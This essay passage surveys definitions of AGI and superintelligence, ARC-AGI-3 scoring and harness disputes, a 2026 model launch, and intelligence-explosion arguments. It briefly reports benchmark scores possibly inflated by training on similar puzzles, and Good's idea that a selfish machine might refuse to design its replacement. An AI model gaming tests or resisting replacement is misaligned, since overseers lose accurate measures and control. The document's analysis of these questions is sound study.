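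The total can also vary with the examiner, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, because they published descriptions of tasks for people to grade by hand instead of a fixed automatic test. This makes the test harder for companies to train for, but it also means new models are not scored automatically. In August 2026, their website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Three awkward machines

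The definitions from OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues sound similar, but they differ when applied to an unusual machine. The conclusions below follow from the wording of each definition.

| Imagined machine | OpenAI's Charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals a very well-educated adult in every ability, but beats people at few jobs | Not AGI | Competent or only Emerging, depending on the list of tasks | AGI |
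| Beats people at most paid work, but remembers nothing from one day to the next | AGI, if it needs little supervision | Depends on whether learning new skills is compulsory | Not AGI: 90 points at most |
| Beats people at every mental task, but the law forbids anyone to use it | Unclear | Superhuman | AGI |

The forgetful machine is the most realistic of the three. An employer could give it written notes each morning, as hospital staff do for the next shift, and that might be good enough for many jobs. Someone who cares about AGI because of its effect on employment would probably side with the Charter here. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict automation, and their view would suit someone who wants to know whether machines have caught up with the human mind.

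### Whether to keep the term

Some researchers would rather not organise the field around AGI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that are hard to reconcile. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for flexible intelligence with reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans, while another definition requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. If both count as AGI, two people who agree that it will arrive by 2030 may be predicting quite different things. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

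Hendrycks and colleagues define several terms that are more specific than AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without human help. Either could arrive before or after AGI. For a government deciding when to act, news that one of these systems exists would be more useful than news that AGI exists.

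Defenders reply that a badly defined term can be given a better definition, which is the purpose of the grid and the score. Morris and colleagues add that the concept captures companies' actual goals, predictions about where the technology is going, and a point at which some people expect extreme risks. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, breadth itself also makes a machine harder to plan for, even if each of its abilities is harmless. A list of specific dangers leaves this out, so people need a word for it.

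This is a good reason to keep the term for describing a direction of research, but a much weaker reason to let anything important depend on whether a system counts as AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that depended on this for years, and it proved awkward. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) traces its history back to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its main investor. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

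The Charter's wording was too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This test is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. A general system might also fail the test, since it could earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

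In October 2025 the companies tried another method. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. A declaration of AGI already mattered less than before, however, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner.

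Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force. This is an inference, since the announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but it is hard to see what else the phrase could mean for the payments.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

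When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He guessed that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Business Standard, OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials. By then, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer seemed to depend on whether AGI had arrived.

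Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a business partner of OpenAI, was blunter, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in this argument he used ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. The complaint has some force, because a critic who has published a standard should apply it or explain what is wrong with it.

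Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but how much such a failure would matter depends on the definition of AGI. It would keep Astra below 100 points if the task were among those that Hendrycks and colleagues test. A single failure would probably not disqualify Astra under the definition by Morris and colleagues, and the Charter's definition excludes tasks that nobody pays for.

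The launch results are most relevant to the Charter's definition. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating longer workflows. These are signs of growing autonomy, but they do not show that Astra outperforms the people who do such work for a living. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor on an independent test by the firm Artificial Analysis, which covered workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

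Astra's reliability is just as hard to establish. Live Science reports that its rate of invented answers was 4.2 per cent in OpenAI's internal tests, while Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent. The gap suggests that the tests measure different things, and none of the definitions specifies which test to use. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test of learning in unfamiliar games gave Astra its most celebrated score, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

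On this evidence, Astra has not met the Charter's definition. Nobody can say whether it is a "Competent AGI" without an agreed list of tasks, though a score from Hendrycks and colleagues' tests would show whether it still lacks long-term memory. Johnson argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. That seems too strong, since the Charter's definition is clear enough to rule out a system that cannot yet do most paid work on its own, even if it is too vague to identify the first one that can.

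OpenAI did make a formal decision about a much narrower ability, cybersecurity. It classified Astra as its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Business Standard explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely unaided. OpenAI then restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users, without having to decide whether Astra was an AGI.

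## AGI defined by how well a system learns new tasks

The definitions from OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly based on which skills a system already has. A rival family of definitions treats general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter give an example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that supports this approach. If someone had changed the rules of chess the night before a match, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would have been useless until its engineers reworked it.

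The two approaches can give different results. A machine stocked with expert answers on law, medicine and accounting might do a great deal of paid work but be unable to learn a card game invented yesterday. A bright ten-year-old would learn the game in minutes but could do almost none of the jobs. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and attribute disagreement about the answer to how much time we allow for solving a problem. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, while a machine with unlimited time can succeed by trying every possibility, which takes little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem permits.

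### An average over every possible environment

After surveying what psychologists had written, Legg and Hutter settled on an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. Almost any game or test fits this scheme. The agent's universal intelligence is:

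Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, averaged over any chance events.
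- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights must be unequal because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. That answer would be wrong on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter want agents that apply Occam's razor to do better on average.

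A toy version has only three environments. The first has two buttons, and pressing the left one earns half a point in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on. In the second, pressing a different button from last time earns those same amounts, starting with the second press. The third is chess, with one point for a win. If their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer), their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024.

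Three agents play. The first presses buttons and makes chess moves at random. The second plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random. The third is a simple learner that makes its first press at random, then repeats any press that earned a reward and switches after any that did not. In the first environment, the learner has an even chance of pressing the left button first and collecting the full point. Otherwise it misses the first half-point and collects the rest, so its average score is 0.75. In the second environment, it earns a reward on every other press, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

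| Agent | Left button pays (weight 1/4) | Switching pays (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Chess program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1885 |
| Simple learner | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.2708 |

Playing chess perfectly adds only a thousandth of a point to a system's score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any setting.

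Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each one. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed set of tests, anyone could build a patterned sequence that passed. A tester could still approximate universal intelligence by generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by program length.

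The choice of *reference machine* causes more trouble, because a program's length depends on the language or idealised computer it is written for. On a machine with chess built in, the program for chess might be 1 bit long and those for the two button games 11 and 12 bits. The chess program would then score about 0.5 and the simple learner about 0.0005. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

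Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an AIXI that is ideal on one reference machine can score close to 0 on another. Their argument uses an environment in which the agent's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so on that machine the AIXI scores close to 0 while agents that start with a different action score close to 1. On another machine, doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen.

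*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself, and the rejection seems at least partly right. Preferring simple explanations helps someone who has to guess, but it doesn't follow that success in a simple world should count twice as much as success in a world one bit more complicated.

### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed another definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He was worried that developers can produce high skill without much intelligence, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. His definition therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence and measures how efficiently a system acquires it across some range of tasks, accounting for the system's *priors* (what it started with), its experience, and how much the tasks differ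 from anything it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent if both started with equal knowledge, but it might not be if its programmer had typed in the winning openings.

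Chollet thinks any measure of intelligence applies to some range of tasks, and that for general AI the range and the starting knowledge should be close to those of humans. This makes his definition easier to test than Legg and Hutter's, which tries to cover every computable environment, but somebody has to choose the tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it. For instance, most people would call an experienced surgeon's judgement intelligent, however long it took her to acquire.

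### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around his definition. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by exploring, then plan a way to reach the goal.

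The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers consider two games too similar if they find a single program that solves both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

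Scoring depends on how many moves a player needs. If h is the number of moves by a typical successful human on a level and a is the number by the AI, the level score is:

S = (h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer moves than the human gets a small bonus, up to a limit. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. A player who completes only the first three of five levels cannot score above 40 per cent for the game.

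The claim that people can solve "100 per cent" of the games means that at least one person solved each game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### Two harnesses and two scores

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, measured against the second-best of ten human players. The foundation then changed the baseline to a more typical player, and the revised paper lists Opus 4.6 highest at launch, with 0.50 per cent. The scores below come from games that the foundation keeps off the public internet.

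| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard type | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard type | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard type | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

*Harness* is another name for scaffolding, the software around a model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it grows long. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time, and that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings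 changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at $18,817, than the standard harness run that scored 62.7 per cent, at $26,098.

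When the foundation launched the test, it barred harnesses from its official results because a clever one may contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing some of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet later said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harnesses with knowledge of the test are off limits but general settings open to every customer are fair. He conceded that this may give some companies' models an advantage over others. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

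TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large gain. But the adapter score seems a better guide to how well Astra learns. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a move ago, and letting a model do the same gives it no knowledge of the games.

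Running on the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

The foundation, which declined to call Astra an AGI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only part of that ability, because they are small, their rules never change by chance, and each has a fixed goal. Learning to run a restaurant, by contrast, involves dealing with unreliable suppliers and other people's moods, and deciding what would count as success. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability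 alignment* (2026) raises the more general worry that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Training could produce such an aptitude. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier version, used the test's own number code for colours, although the prompt did not include it. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of similar material. Claude Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model.

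This matters a great deal for Chollet's definition, because it divides by experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a new game. It doesn't count the games the model may have practised on beforehand or the computing it does between moves. A model that had played a million similar games would be like the program that had played 5 million practice games, but its score would look the same as that of a model that learns quickly without such practice. Hiding the test games helps only as far as they differ from any practice games a developer could make.

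### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers object that the "G" in AGI describes nothing real. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised. One of them is Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that we call ourselves general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can beat him, so he is good only by human standards. Bats find their way by echo, which people do poorly. Legg and Hutter had already suspected that the brain was "quite specialised" and might not score very highly on their own measure.

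Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These show that no learning or search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, a machine might observe three times whether a light is on or off, then predict its fourth state. There are sixteen possible sequences of four states. A machine that always predicts the pattern will continue is right in eight of them, and so is a machine that always predicts it will break.

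But this result depends on counting all sixteen sequences equally, and there is no reason to think our world is equally likely to be any of them. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple patterns more weight, which is why the simple learner could beat the random player in the toy version. Goldfeder and colleagues add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. That is a good argument against a machine that excels at everything, but universal intelligence is a scale, and one agent can score higher than another without coming near the top.

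Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument about humans confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their answer is stronger, because even a cheap laptop could run any program if it had enough time and memory, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that.

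Their conclusion is still stronger than their evidence. "General" doesn't have to mean unlimited, since a general store doesn't sell everything, and Chollet acknowledges that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The chess example also partly counts against them. Carlsen cannot outplay a computer, but people wrote the program that beats him, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that writing one is not particularly hard. Because people can build what they lack, their evolution confines them less than their unaided chess would suggest.

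Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the choice of term matters because a field's name for its goal affects what people try to build. They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in human ability. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. This keeps the central idea of Legg, Hutter and Chollet but drops the claim to generality. The word "important" raises the same problem as "economically valuable" in OpenAI's definition, because somebody has to decide which tasks qualify. Their standard is also higher than that of most AGI definitions, because a system that learned everything only as well as people do would not meet it.

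## Superhuman AI and superintelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues put "superhuman" in the name of their goal, but machines have long been superhuman at single tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive, and the chess program Stockfish can beat any grandmaster. The word *superhuman* compares a machine with the best people at a particular task, so it means little without a named task. Stockfish is superhuman at winning chess games but much worse than a patient adult at teaching a child to play.

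Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on how it is compared with people. A program that translates a contract in two seconds is superhuman if only speed counts, but perhaps not if accuracy counts too. It also matters whether the people may use tools. No engineer working by hand can calculate the loads on a bridge as fast as software can, but an engineer who has the software can also notice a mistake in the measurements of the river.

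A *superintelligence* would have to be far better than people at nearly everything that takes thought. Ten thousand programs on one computer, each superhuman at its own task, would not qualify, because they would fail at any task for which nobody had written a program. They would also struggle with most ordinary jobs, which combine many tasks.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The idea of superhuman AI is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) opened by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. He thought computers were already better than people at routine calculation but worse at imagination, so an ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass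 people at imagination too.

Good's definition requires a machine to be far better than the best individual in every field. It must argue far better than the best barrister and design far better than the best architect. But the definition doesn't compare the machine with groups, so a machine could meet it and still take longer to design an airliner than a company with ten thousand engineers.

Most people now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" is more lenient than Good's "all", since a superintelligence could still do poorly in a few domains. Bostrom's wording is also vaguer than Good's, because "human cognitive performance" could refer to a typical person or to the best. If it meant a typical person, a machine only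 as good as a competent specialist in every field might qualify, since most people know almost nothing about most fields. It makes more sense to read Bostrom as meaning the best people in each field.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Pablo's short reference entry *Speed superintelligence*, which cites the book, specifies that the comparison is with a typical human mind.

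A digital copy of somebody's brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original could get through the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a one-second wait for an answer would feel like 17 minutes. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. That would not help it much with chemistry, where a six-week experiment would seem to last 115 years. So its lead over people would be much larger in mathematics than in any work that has to wait for physical processes or for other people.

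It is also unclear how much a typical mind would gain from thinking faster. An ordinary person with a thousand years to study physics might make discoveries as important as Einstein's, or might only become very well read. In some domains, such as comforting a friend, extra thinking time probably helps only a little. A system could therefore be a speed superintelligence and still fall short of Bostrom's general definition.

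A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. A million copies of one human-level AI, organised like a very large research institute, would be an example. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

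Many tasks don't divide well. Engineers describe the limit with a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, and n workers split the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the job is sequential, ten workers finish it about 5 times as fast as one, and a million workers finish it just under 10 times as fast. Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes. If one of a million copies misreads an experiment, the others may misread it in the same way, so a second opinion from them adds little.

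Bostrom's standard for the collective form is the highest of the three. The group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Those systems presumably include today's companies and the scientific community, so this is close to comparing the group with humanity working together. The definition also depends on the date at which it is applied, since the scientists of 2026 and their computers might well qualify by the standards of 1700.

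It can be hard to say whether such a group is one intelligence or several. Good (1962) considered machines that communicate with one another and concluded that, if the links were close enough, counting them as one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". However we count the group, its danger and usefulness depend on what it can do.

A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The usual comparison is with animals. A chimpanzee would not prove a theorem even with a thousand years or a million colleagues, and some of the work a quality superintelligence could do would be similarly out of our reach. Bostrom argues that our own advantage over animals comes largely from our brains and not just from belonging to a huge civilisation, because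 even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills that no other animal has.

One objection to quality superintelligence is that it differs from human intelligence only in speed, since a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program. The words "in practice" rule this out. Computing a single token of a network with a hundred billion weights by hand would take thousands of years, and the person doing it need not understand the result any more than Searle understood Chinese in his room. But the objection shows that the border between speed and quality depends on how much time we allow.

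Quality superintelligence is hard to illustrate, since nobody can describe an idea that people are unable to have. We might still recognise a superintelligent system from its work. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, so mathematicians could confirm that a machine had proved a conjecture they had failed to prove for centuries. That would be evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but showing superintelligence would take similar evidence from many other fields.

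### From AGI to superintelligence

Neither the definitions of AGI nor Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes the claim that AGI would become superintelligent almost at once, though people often speak as if it would. Bostrom treats how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent as a separate question. *Superintelligence 6*, a later guide from the same reading group, explains that he takes it up in the chapter after the one on the three forms.

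The argument for a fast transition also comes from Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the later paper, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass us at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design even better machines, leaving human intelligence "far behind".

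Good's later argument begins with a machine that is already far better than any human designer. AGI is a lower starting point. A machine that matches a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, might be as good at designing AI as most well-educated adults are, which is not good at all. The argument from AGI therefore needs two premises that Good's definition gave him for free or that he took for granted:

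1. The machine can do AI research at least as well as the people who built it.
2. Each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the fact that the easy improvements run out.

Supporters can defend the first premise by pointing out that companies can copy software. If an AI were only as good as one capable researcher, a company with enough chips could still run a hundred thousand copies of it.

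The second premise is more doubtful, and much depends on it. If the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so any number of redesigns would fit into two years. If each redesign instead takes one and a half times as long as the last, because the remaining problems are harder, five redesigns take more than thirteen years. The size of the gains also matters. If each redesign brings half the improvement of the previous one, all the later ones together add no more than the first did, however quickly they come.

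The main objection is that research also requires experiments. Researchers often have to train a model to learn whether an idea works, which is slow and expensive. By Amdahl's law, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who think infinitely fast will only double its pace. Supporters reply that cleverer researchers would need fewer experiments, which is plausible, but nobody knows how many fewer.

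Good saw another obstacle, that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes the more basic objection that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is. This matters because the term "explosion" suggests a single quantity that rises all at once. A machine might become much better at writing code without becoming any better at negotiating with an electricity company, and it might need both skills to keep growing.

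Models improved quickly in 2026, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, heads of technology companies suggested slowing development to reduce the risk of losing control. But fast progress doesn't show that AI is making that progress by itself, because more chips, money and human researchers would also raise scores.

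To measure AI's contribution, a laboratory would have to compare how quickly its researchers make progress with and without it, using the same amount of computing. Knowing AI's share of the work would not be enough. If AI wrote nine-tenths of a laboratory's code but people still chose which experiments to run, those choices might limit how quickly research progressed. Rising test scores make the first premise more plausible, since they show that models are acquiring more of the skills research needs. They are much weaker evidence about whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

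### What governments mean by the word

On 29 September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would have the US Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its definition of "artificial superintelligence" refers to superhuman cognitive performance and to operating autonomously over long periods. Bostrom's definition does not require such autonomy. Good imagined "futuristic oracles" in 1962. An oracle that answered every question better than any expert, but did nothing until asked, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but might not be one under the bill.

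Exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the word a quite different meaning. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term has the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would seem to include a program that recommends films.

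A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was borrowing a technical term. According to the order, the reason for the change is that today's systems far exceed what scientists envisioned when the name "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years ago. So the order uses "super" to compare machines with the expectations of the 1950s, whereas Good and Bostrom compare them with people.

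The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The proposal must reflect the capabilities the order describes, chiefly amplifying human ingenuity and helping people achieve what was previously impossible. A microscope also helps people do what was previously impossible, so the new definition might not require a machine to outperform humans. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change the legal definition and that a broader or narrower one could change which products existing laws cover.

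The new usage may spread beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, will make the term mandatory. If it does, investors could not tell from a company's statement that it sells "super intelligence" how its products compare with people.

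On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments, which The Tribune quotes at length, do not depend on a model reaching any threshold of superintelligence. This is sensible, because a company can check whether its models break into other people's computers without first deciding how intelligent the models are. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of its board to oversee them.

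### Four hard cases

The table applies the categories to four machines. The mind column uses Searle's question of whether the machine has a mind, and the last column uses Bostrom's definition unless otherwise noted.

| Machine | Narrow AI? | Has a mind? | AGI? | Superhuman? | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No, unless very simple programs have minds | No | At chess | No |
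| Machine equal to the median adult at everything | No | Disputed | Yes for Legg and Goertzel; no under OpenAI's Charter or for Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No |
| Digital copy of a human mind, run a thousand times faster | No | Yes if strong AI is true; not from its program alone if Searle is right | Yes under most definitions | Wherever speed decides the result | Speed superintelligence; perhaps not under the general definition |
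| 2026 model that beats experts at some tasks and fails at easy ones | No | Disputed | Not under the Charter; otherwise depends on the tests | Only where it beats the best people, not just most experts | No |

The median machine is harder to build than it sounds, because even a cheap computer is superhuman at arithmetic and engineers would have to limit the machine to keep it at the human average. A real AGI would almost certainly be superhuman at something from the start. A million median machines might also form a collective superintelligence, even if each one were ordinary.

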